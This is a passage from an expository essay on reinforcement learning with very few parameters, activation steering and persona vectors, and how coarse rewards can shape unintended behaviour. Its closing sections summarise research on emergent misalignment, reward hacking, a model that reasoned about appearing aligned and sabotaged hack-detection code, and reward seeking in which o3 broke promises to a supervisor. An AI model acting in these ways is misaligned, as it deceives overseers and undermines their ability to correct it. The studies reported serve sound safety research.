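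Millidge calls all this speculative, and one of his arguments goes too far. He says that supervised training on a model's own correct answers works less well than reinforcement learning because the supervised objective covers every token. But if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE without a baseline makes the same update as supervised training on fresh correct answers. The difference must come from something else, such as also learning from wrong answers or replacing old answers with new ones more often.

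### Searching by random changes

With only 13 numbers to set, a developer might not need gradients at all. *Evolution strategies* make many copies of a model, add a different random change to the weights of each, and score every copy on the task. The new weights are

θ′ = θ + α × the average of (Rᵢ − R̄)εᵢ,

where θ stands for the old weights, α sets the step size, εᵢ is the random change to copy i, Rᵢ is that copy's score and R̄ is the average score. This is weight perturbation with several copies tested at once, so the earlier formula for random nudges applies. For 13 numbers, 14 copies put 14/28 = 50 percent of the step's squared length along the gradient, which is an angle of 45 degrees. For 7.6 billion weights, the same accuracy would take 7.6 billion copies.

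The formula assumes exact scores, but at an accuracy of 76 percent, a test on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Detecting small differences in accuracy would therefore require each copy to answer many problems. The method has an advantage for long answers if the copies always write their most likely token, because randomness then enters once per copy instead of at every token, and the noise does not build up as the answer gets longer.

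Malladi and colleagues' experiments with random nudges suggest that changing all the weights can still work if few directions matter for the task. TinyLoRA's success also supports this. Its 13 directions are partly random, so if they contain a good solution, good solutions are probably common near the starting weights.

### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding only the format by 13.8. Training on a single problem with a correct answer raised it by 26.0. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the number of bits in the reward limits only what the model can learn from it about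 right and wrong, not how much its score can improve.

*Spurious Rewards* uses *clipping* to explain why random rewards, which should push each behavior down as often as up, strengthen the model's existing habits. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore blocks some increases for rare tokens but none for very common ones, so the model does more of what it already tends to do. One such habit was reasoning in computer code, which tended to give better answers. With spurious rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65 percent to more than 90 percent, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random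 rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen had memorized some of the test problems. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6 percent of the time, while a Llama model did so 3.8 percent of the time. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers.

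Part of the gain may only make up for the standard chat format, which had lowered the Qwen model's score before training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that training largely reversed that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related complaint about several such studies, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both the clipping and the contamination accounts, and argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

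Leaked answers cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took saved versions of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its training, and trained each with either correct or random rewards. An early version, trained on 34 billion tokens, barely improved with either. At the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points to a starting accuracy of 2.5 percent, while random rewards added 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

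The results behind that last figure varied a lot. Four of the eight runs reached between 59 and 77.5 percent and produced most of the gain. Random rewards added more than 10 points to only three of the twelve mid-training versions and made some worse.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs with random rewards rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 percent. The prompt and the model's existing abilities must have supplied the information missing from the reward. But picking the best of 32 runs by its test score can add as much as 5 bits of information about correctness, so averages are more reliable than best runs.

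A model can improve when trained on random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, but how much it improves depends heavily on the model. OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining gained about 18 times as much from correct rewards as from random ones, so the information in the reward clearly mattered for that model.

### Better odds or new abilities?

Many researchers think reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do. Much of their evidence comes from *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised its single-attempt success rate from about 10 to 19 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the base model solved 61.6 percent and the trained model 61.4 percent.

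A higher success rate per attempt could produce this pattern. A model that solves a problem on 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Raising that 1 percent to 50 makes a big difference to a user but hardly changes pass@256. Pass@256 also overstates the ability of models that guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 varied attempts will sometimes include the right one by luck.

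To find where in an answer the improvement lies, Zhang and colleagues generated answers with the untrained model but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the untrained model's. These substitutions replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 percent.

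Imitating the trained model's other visible habits did not work. It often wrote "Wait" before checking something, but inserting "Wait" into the untrained model's answers by a fixed rule lowered accuracy from 10 to 4.5 percent. Training mostly taught the model which token to choose at which moment, which is probably more than a matter of style. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts (pass@256), about 6 points more than the trained model alone. Some of the trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own pass@256 would indicate.

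*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create abilities by improving the simple steps from which a model builds a longer solution. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so a researcher who samples 256 answers will almost certainly see no correct ones. If training on easier problems raises each step to 95 percent, the model solves the problem 36 percent of the time. It has in practice gained a new ability without learning any new steps.

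Longer training gives such steps more time to improve. Zhang and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* also cites studies in which pass@k itself rose substantially. These results count against the strong claim that reinforcement learning never adds an ability, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that it has to start from steps the model sometimes gets right.

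Changes in the weights also suggest that training builds on what the model already has. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights changed by reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning targeted the weights that matter most to each matrix's strongest components. Reinforcement learning mostly avoided those weights and barely changed the components' strengths, even in tasks where the model used tools over several turns. For a given starting model, the changes fell in the same regions across different datasets and learning rules, so the model's existing structure largely determined where they occurred.

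Such updates often look sparse, with most weights apparently unchanged, partly because of rounding. In a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves the stored value at 1.

*The Path Not Taken* also warns that adapters aligned with the strongest components suit reinforcement learning poorly, yet TinyLoRA uses exactly those components and works. The two findings may be compatible, since the path that unrestricted training takes need not be the only one to a good solution. A small change in the weights also doesn't prove that ability changed little, because a slight shift in a few tokens can redirect a whole answer.

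### A guarantee from a short description

An update that takes few bits to describe has little room to memorize its training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to prove, with 95 percent confidence, a minimum accuracy for a trained model on new problems of the same kind. They start from the measured accuracy and subtract a penalty. Its main part is roughly

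√(C ln 2 / 2m),

where C is the length of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. For mathematics, C was 7,726 and m was 456,285, which gives about 7.7 percentage points. An adapter with 3 million numbers at 2 bits each would bring a penalty of more than 200 points, and the guarantee would be worthless.

Each update was 3,984 TinyLoRA numbers, rounded to one of five levels. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. To find these updates, the researchers first trained a much larger adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained the small one to match it token by token. Training the small adapter directly on rewards gave guarantees 15 percent lower on average. A few thousand bits could hold most of what the larger adapter had learned, but the small adapter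 learned it better from token-by-token feedback than from one bit per answer.

Zhu, Alur and Kang also tested each trained model on the other three kinds of task, which bears on Ord's worry about breadth. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was above the untrained model's score. Training on mathematics helped with all three other subjects, but training on database queries did not help with mathematics. Some of the transfer may be shallow, because the general-knowledge test accepted only answers in a box, a format the mathematics training had also rewarded.

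## How well can a few numbers inside a language model steer it?

Reward training with a tiny adapter changes a model's weights, but researchers can also steer a model without changing them, by adding a fixed pattern called a *steering vector* to its activations while it runs. A single number sets how strongly the vector is applied. Once the vector is chosen, that number is a broadcast signal that selects among behaviors the model has already learned.

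### Making a steering vector

At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for every token, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a flattering and a frank answer to the same question, and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the average difference,

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻),

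where h⁺ is the activation for the text that shows the behavior and h⁻ is the activation for the text that doesn't. When the model later writes a new answer, the researcher replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv.

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the behavior.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two flattering answers give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2), and two frank answers give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The vector is (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1). If a new question produces the activation (2, 2), adding the vector with an α of 0.5 changes it to (3.5, 1.5). If later layers produce flattery whenever the first number is above 3, the answer will be flattering. The second number has changed as well, even if it concerns something else, such as the length of the answer.

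This is the simplest kind of conditioning described earlier, in which a signal m adds dm to a unit's total. Here α is m, and each entry of v is one unit's d. The difference is that training sets d in a conditioned network, while steering researchers measure v after training.

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the method to 2023, when Turner and colleagues computed each vector as the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In 2024 Rimsky and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs, which made the vectors more robust.

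Subtraction can find a useful vector if the *linear representation hypothesis* holds, meaning that networks represent many concepts as roughly straight directions in activation space. The step from "man" to "woman" would then be close to the step from "king" to "queen", and one direction could shift a trait in many contexts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) discusses such examples but notes that it is unclear exactly why steering works.

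The direction matters, though. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion weights toward and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On two-choice questions, the steering vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length did almost nothing.

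### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, in work from Anthropic, automated this procedure for character traits. Building one of their *persona vectors* requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). As Heyman and Vandeputte describe in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the pipeline generates five instructions that bring out the trait, five that bring out its opposite, and 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. Another language model grades each answer on how strongly it shows the trait and how coherent it is. The traits included evil, sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts), apathy and humor.

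Developers can subtract a persona vector while the model runs, or use it to monitor how strongly a trait is present. They can also add it during fine-tuning, which is called *preventative steering*. For example, if the training examples call for a sycophancy level of 3 and the vector already supplies 2, the weights need to learn only 1, which is the level that remains after the developer removes the vector.

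In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues reran the original pipeline for sycophancy and hallucination on one Llama and two Qwen models. The unmodified models showed these traits at levels between 4 and 34 percent, and subtracting the vectors as the models ran brought every level below 6 percent. Coherence stayed above 89 percent except under the strongest steering against hallucination in Llama, which reduced it to 40 percent.

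Preventative steering had more to counteract, because the fine-tuning data pushed the traits to between 89 and 100 percent. At its strongest setting, it held sycophancy to 28, 60 and 76 percent in the three models, and hallucination to between 70 and 95 percent. General ability hardly declined, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varying by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed.

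That good result came with a large side effect. The hallucination vector changed the models' responses to harmful requests more than it changed hallucination. On one safety test, the share of harmful requests that Llama fulfilled fell from 61 to 22 percent, and the smaller Qwen model's share fell from 72 to 4 percent. This was an improvement, but much of it may only have reversed damage from the fine-tuning. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which were good on some safety tests and bad on others. Each figure comes from a single run.

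More than one direction can steer the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reused vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, to reduce sycophancy. Selected role vectors reduced it 68 percent as much as a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98 percent as much in a Qwen model. They pointed in rather different directions from the purpose-made vector.

### The assistant axis

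Persona vectors start from a chosen trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the main ways a model's characters differ. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations for each role and compared the averages.

Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The strongest direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the roles fell in a similar order along it in all three models. The models' usual assistant character was near one end. Lu and colleagues defined the *assistant axis* as the average activation for this default character minus the average activation for the other roles.

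Steering along the axis changed how firmly a model kept its identity. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said it was a language model developed in China. When pushed away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that told the models to play harmful characters.

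The axis can also be used to track how a model shifts during a conversation. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position. In several case studies, models encouraged delusions or social isolation after they had drifted.

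To prevent this, the researchers used *activation capping*, which acts only when a model strays too far:

h′ = h + v × max(τ − h·v, 0).

Here v has length 1, h·v is the position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, an activation at 3 moves up to 5 and one at 7 doesn't change. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent. Scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. But the researchers chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so results on new tests could be worse. They also think a single straight line probably misses part of the assistant's character.

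### One coefficient against a prompt

A user can change a model's character much more simply by asking it to. A prompt carries far more information than a coefficient. Raj tried nine values of α, and a choice among nine carries about 3.2 bits. By Ord's figures of 3 to 16 bits per token, a 20-token instruction carries 60 to 320 bits. The steering vector contains thousands of numbers, but they are the same for every question.

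A prompt also changes a model's activations unevenly. Heyman and Vandeputte found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so they trained a version that uses each token's activation to set the strength there. They compared the methods at matched levels of coherence and scored persona traits from 0 to 100. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the plain difference of averages at one layer scored 30, prompting scored 96, and the adaptive version, applied at all layers, also scored 96. In a Qwen model, the scores were 35, 72 and 84, in the same order.

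The standard comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested 500 concepts on two Gemma models. A judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. Prompting averaged 0.89, fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter 0.62, the best steering method 0.54 and the plain difference of averages 0.24. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes another result, that sparse autoencoders performed poorly. These are networks used to look for meaningful directions without labeled examples.

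On the same benchmark, Heyman and Vandeputte's adaptive method later scored 1.12 on the larger model, compared with 1.08 for prompting. But AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on 15 measures. No activation-steering method produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects in total. Prompts also transferred better to other languages. On the smaller Gemma model, prompting kept all of its benefit when the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, while the difference of averages kept 46 percent.

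How well steering works also depends on the kind of behavior. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 91 out of 100 and prompting 88. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51 and prompting 89. One plausible reason is that a single direction can strengthen a tendency in every sentence, but imitating Curie convincingly takes different facts at different moments. Putting her name in a prompt lets the model recall those facts as it needs them.

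Steering and prompting can also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested how accurately Gemma 2 9B followed formatting instructions and got 86 percent with a prompt, 72 percent with their best steering method and 93 percent with prompting and steering combined.

### Too strong, or in the wrong direction

As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength α, most traits grew stronger up to a moderate value and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Strong steering probably pushes activations so far from their usual range that later layers can't process them well.

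For each combination of model, behavior and direction, Raj looked for the most effective steering strength that kept losses on three general tests within a set limit, then checked that strength on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of the 56 combinations passed, compared with 40 at 3 points and 43 at 5 points. The result for the 1-point limit may look worse than it is, because small samples make a loss of under 1 point hard to rule out.

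Steering that passed those tests could still weaken other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, although Raj used only 64 problems. Effects on multiple-choice questions also did not always carry over to free writing. In written answers, steering raised or lowered sycophancy as intended, but hallucination increased slightly with steering in either direction.

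Steering can also make larger models less capable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method for making Llama 3.3 70B more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The method was supposed to steer only dishonest text, but it misclassified neutral text as dishonest and steered that too.

Steering one trait often shifts others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured these shifts among 67 behaviors in three models and found them widespread. They were often asymmetric, in that steering toward A could strengthen B while steering toward B weakened A. The angle between two steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the pattern, so a developer cannot rule out a side effect just because the vectors look unrelated. However, the paper's forecasting method predicted many side effects in advance.

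Some vectors fail from the start because their example pairs differ in conflicting directions. Suppose four pairs give differences of (2, 0), (−2, 0.4), (0, 2) and (0.4, −2). Each pair differs by about 2, but the average is only (0.1, 0.1), which is not close to any of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that such cancellation is the main cause of unreliable steering. Even a good vector can fail on a particular prompt. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failure, accounting for 30 to 90 percent of cases, involved prompts whose activations pointed against the steering direction. According to the paper, the model did not represent the concept for those prompts, so there was nothing to amplify.

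### Training the numbers instead of measuring them

Reinforcement learning can set the entries of a steering vector directly. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) froze the model's weights, trained only steering vectors, and nearly matched full fine-tuning in most of its mathematics tests. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that the vector at the last layer mainly changed the first token of an answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Opening words also mattered in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

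*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, November 2026) applied the idea of training very few numbers to robots. Tcheng and Zhu used a model with 7 billion weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They changed one aspect of its style, how high it carries an object, by training between 8 and 384 numbers with TinyLoRA, the adapter that needed only 13 numbers for mathematics. They trained on two simulated tasks that involved moving a bowl. The reward was higher when the arm carried the bowl higher, with a penalty if the success rate fell below 90 percent. They then tested each version on these two tasks and eight others in the same scene.

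| Method | Average rise in carry height | Success on trained tasks | Success on eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 mm | 99% | 96% |
| Adding "high" to the instruction | about 2 mm | 100% | 96% |
| 256 numbers, evolution strategy | 127 mm | 92% | 24% |
| 256 numbers, GRPO | 65 mm | 93% | 54% |

The prompt had almost no effect, perhaps because the robot model had never learned to connect the word "high" with a way of carrying things. Increasing the activation of 20 neurons associated with upward movement slightly reduced carry height on the trained tasks at the lower of two strengths. At the higher strength, the robot almost never succeeded at any task.

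The trained numbers worked, but they made the model much worse at the other tasks. Tcheng and Zhu recovered much of the lost performance by multiplying the finished update by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.6, the GRPO version still carried the bowl 32 mm higher, and success on the other tasks returned to 93 percent. Changing the factor moves the model along a straight line in weight space, much like the signal in Benjamin and colleagues' networks, so one number can adjust the style without retraining.

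GRPO made better use of additional parameters. Tcheng and Zhu compared the methods by scaling each update until success on the other tasks was 90 percent. With 256 numbers, GRPO changed the style nearly four times as much as the evolution strategy did, even though the evolution strategy used more practice attempts. With only 8 numbers, the evolution strategy did better. This fits the formula for random nudges, since adding numbers gives the evolution strategy more directions to guess in, while GRPO can calculate how each weight affected the robot's choices. However, the researchers trained each version only once and did not test a real robot, so the exact size at which GRPO overtakes the evolution strategy is uncertain.

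### How a steering vector differs from a neuromodulator

Like a neuromodulator, a steering vector has widespread effects. Adding it at one layer changes what all later layers receive and affects later tokens. The entries of v act somewhat like receptors, because they determine how strongly each unit responds to the single level α. But receptors belong to the receiving cells, while a researcher supplies v from outside. Neuromodulators can also change gain and synaptic strength, whereas the vector only adds to activity.

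A larger difference is how each signal got its meaning. Evolution and development shaped hunger hormones together with the circuits that respond to them, so those circuits can handle the state that hunger puts the brain in. Researchers usually add a steering vector after training, so the later layers were not trained with it. Similarly, in the recurrent networks described earlier, a large change that had been part of training did less harm than a small unfamiliar one.

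The assistant axis falls somewhere in between. Lu and colleagues compared Gemma 2 27B with its base version, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and found nearly the same main directions among roles in both. When they steered base models toward the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive work such as therapy or consulting. The later training seems to have built on a direction the model already used, so steering along it is more like strengthening an existing signal than adding a foreign one.

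Natural signals also change in response to their results. Eating reverses the hormonal changes that drove an animal to look for food, but a fixed α steers the model just as strongly after it has done what the developer wanted. Activation capping and Heyman and Vandeputte's adaptive vectors adjust to the model's current activations, but neither uses information about whether the answer turned out well.

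## Why do coarse signals sometimes steer the wrong thing?

A reward depends on how well an answer turned out, but it contains no information about why. When several inner rules earn the same score in training, the network's structure, its starting weights and sometimes chance determine which one it learns. The difference between the rules shows only in situations that training did not cover.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions two well-known cases. An agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, which worked in training because the coin was always at the right-hand end. A network for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. This also worked in training, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients.

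### A nine-to-one split

The smallest example of this problem has two features and two weights, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example the features occur together, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the correct output is 1. Any weights that satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly. These include w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which use only the second feature, and w₁ = ⅓ and w₂ = 0, which use only the first.

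Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂. If both start at zero, they end at 0.3 and 0.1. The first feature then contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to the output and the second contributes 0.1. The first feature's strength increases both its weight and the effect of that weight on the output, so a 3 to 1 ratio between the inputs becomes a 9 to 1 ratio between their contributions.

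Suppose the first feature is the right-hand wall, the second is the coin, and the designer cared only about the coin. The problem doesn't show up during training. But the output is 0.9 instead of 0 when the wall appears without the coin, and 0.1 instead of 1 when the coin appears without the wall.

Early luck can also decide between rules. A strategy that a model happens to try first gets rewarded, so the model tries it more often. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" learning. In an extreme case, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model score its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and trained it on those scores (*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*). Before this training, the model always identified itself as Qwen. Sixty runs with the same prompts in the same order produced models including one that claimed human-like feelings,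 a Party loyalist and a "Guardian Angel of China". Zhong calls this a toy project, and few developers would use a reward with so little outside content, but it shows how far a network can drift when the reward doesn't constrain it.

A high reward is still some evidence that a network has learned its task. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with a small network that chose about half the symbols in each stream, while the rest were chosen at random. In one task, the network earned a reward if the stream ended with an even number of 1s. A perfect player tracks whether the count is odd or even and makes it even if it gets to choose the last symbol. This strategy wins 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random play.

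A basic learning rule, REINFORCE with a learned baseline, never did better than random play on this task, even with five times the training. Allchin could not read the count from the network's activity either. A network that isn't yet tracking the count wins half the time whichever symbol it picks, so the reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Networks also failed to learn the hidden state in 86 of 103 new tasks where, as here, no symbol ever makes the earlier history irrelevant. Most of those networks earned poor rewards too, and few earned high ones. A network can earn the reward for the wrong reason only if the task contains a shortcut that works.

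### Traits that rise with the reward

Even when a model learns the intended task, training can change other things about it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for the spread of traits in a population. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

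Suppose a model writes 50 answers in a confident tone, of which 30 are right, and 50 in a hesitant tone, of which 20 are right. If training replaces all 100 answers with copies of the right ones, the confident share rises from 50 to 60 percent, because 30 of the 50 right answers are confident. In the equation, the covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives the same increase, 0.1. If the success rates stay the same, ten rounds bring the confident share to 98 percent, although the reward depends only on whether an answer is right.

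In an earlier example, the habit of beginning with "Sure" canceled out because it was equally common in right and wrong answers. A trait that is even slightly more common in right answers does not cancel out, whether or not it helps produce them. The equation's estimates closely matched what Soubki and colleagues found in language models trained with GRPO.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Sometimes the accompanying change is much larger than a change of tone. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, its answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, or dangerous advice for someone who was bored. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned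 in this way, compared with none from the original model.

The broad change did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the circumstances in which it wrote the code. The training was supervised fine-tuning, which provides many more bits than a reward does, and even that signal can leave open which rule a model should learn.

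The broad rule also seems to be easier to learn. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and tried to confine the bad advice to medicine. They had to add a penalty for changing the models' behavior on other subjects, and when they removed it and kept training, the models drifted toward general misalignment. The general solution fitted the training data better for a given size of change in the weights. Similarly, in the two-feature network, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. The squares of the learned weights, 0.3 and 0.1, add up to 0.1, compared with 1 for the intended weights, 0 and 1.

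In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but was better aligned overall. They found none among the strong runs. Misalignment varied across questions, and a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depended partly on the starting model.

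### Cheating with permission

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as making a program exit with a success code before its tests have run. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model documents describing such hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training where the hacks could work.

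The model learned to hack, and around the same time other kinds of misbehavior increased. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved as an agent.

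The researchers then told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in this setting, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked almost every time it could, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. The same hacks earned the same rewards in both cases. My best reading is that only the model trained without permission learned that it was the kind of system that cheats, which fits the security-class examples. What the receiver learns from a reward therefore depends on how it represents the behavior that earned it.

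A 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that common remedies like inoculation can hide misalignment, so that it appears only when the prompt contains particular cues.

### Siding with the grader

In almost any training task, a model can earn a high reward by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

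The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only preferences and never showed a model acting on them. Any difference in how the copies then behaved showed whose preference had more influence.

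They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 24 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

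A simpler test used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The relative influence of the other three changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents in general. Training that rewarded hacking had a similar effect. It raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

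The evidence that reward seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward seeking, or the invented documents may have worked less well on it.

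Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward seeking.

Training on many tasks can favor reasoning about the grader over tricks that each work on only one task. As a toy example, suppose each trick starts out a million times as common as reasoning about the grader, and each round of training multiplies the weight of any strategy that succeeds by 1.02. After 1,000 rounds on a single task, that task's trick is still a million times as common, because both strategies have grown equally. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each trick grows for only 100 rounds, while reasoning about the grader grows for all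 1,000. The extra 900 rounds multiply its weight by about 55 million, making it about 55 times as common as each trick. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

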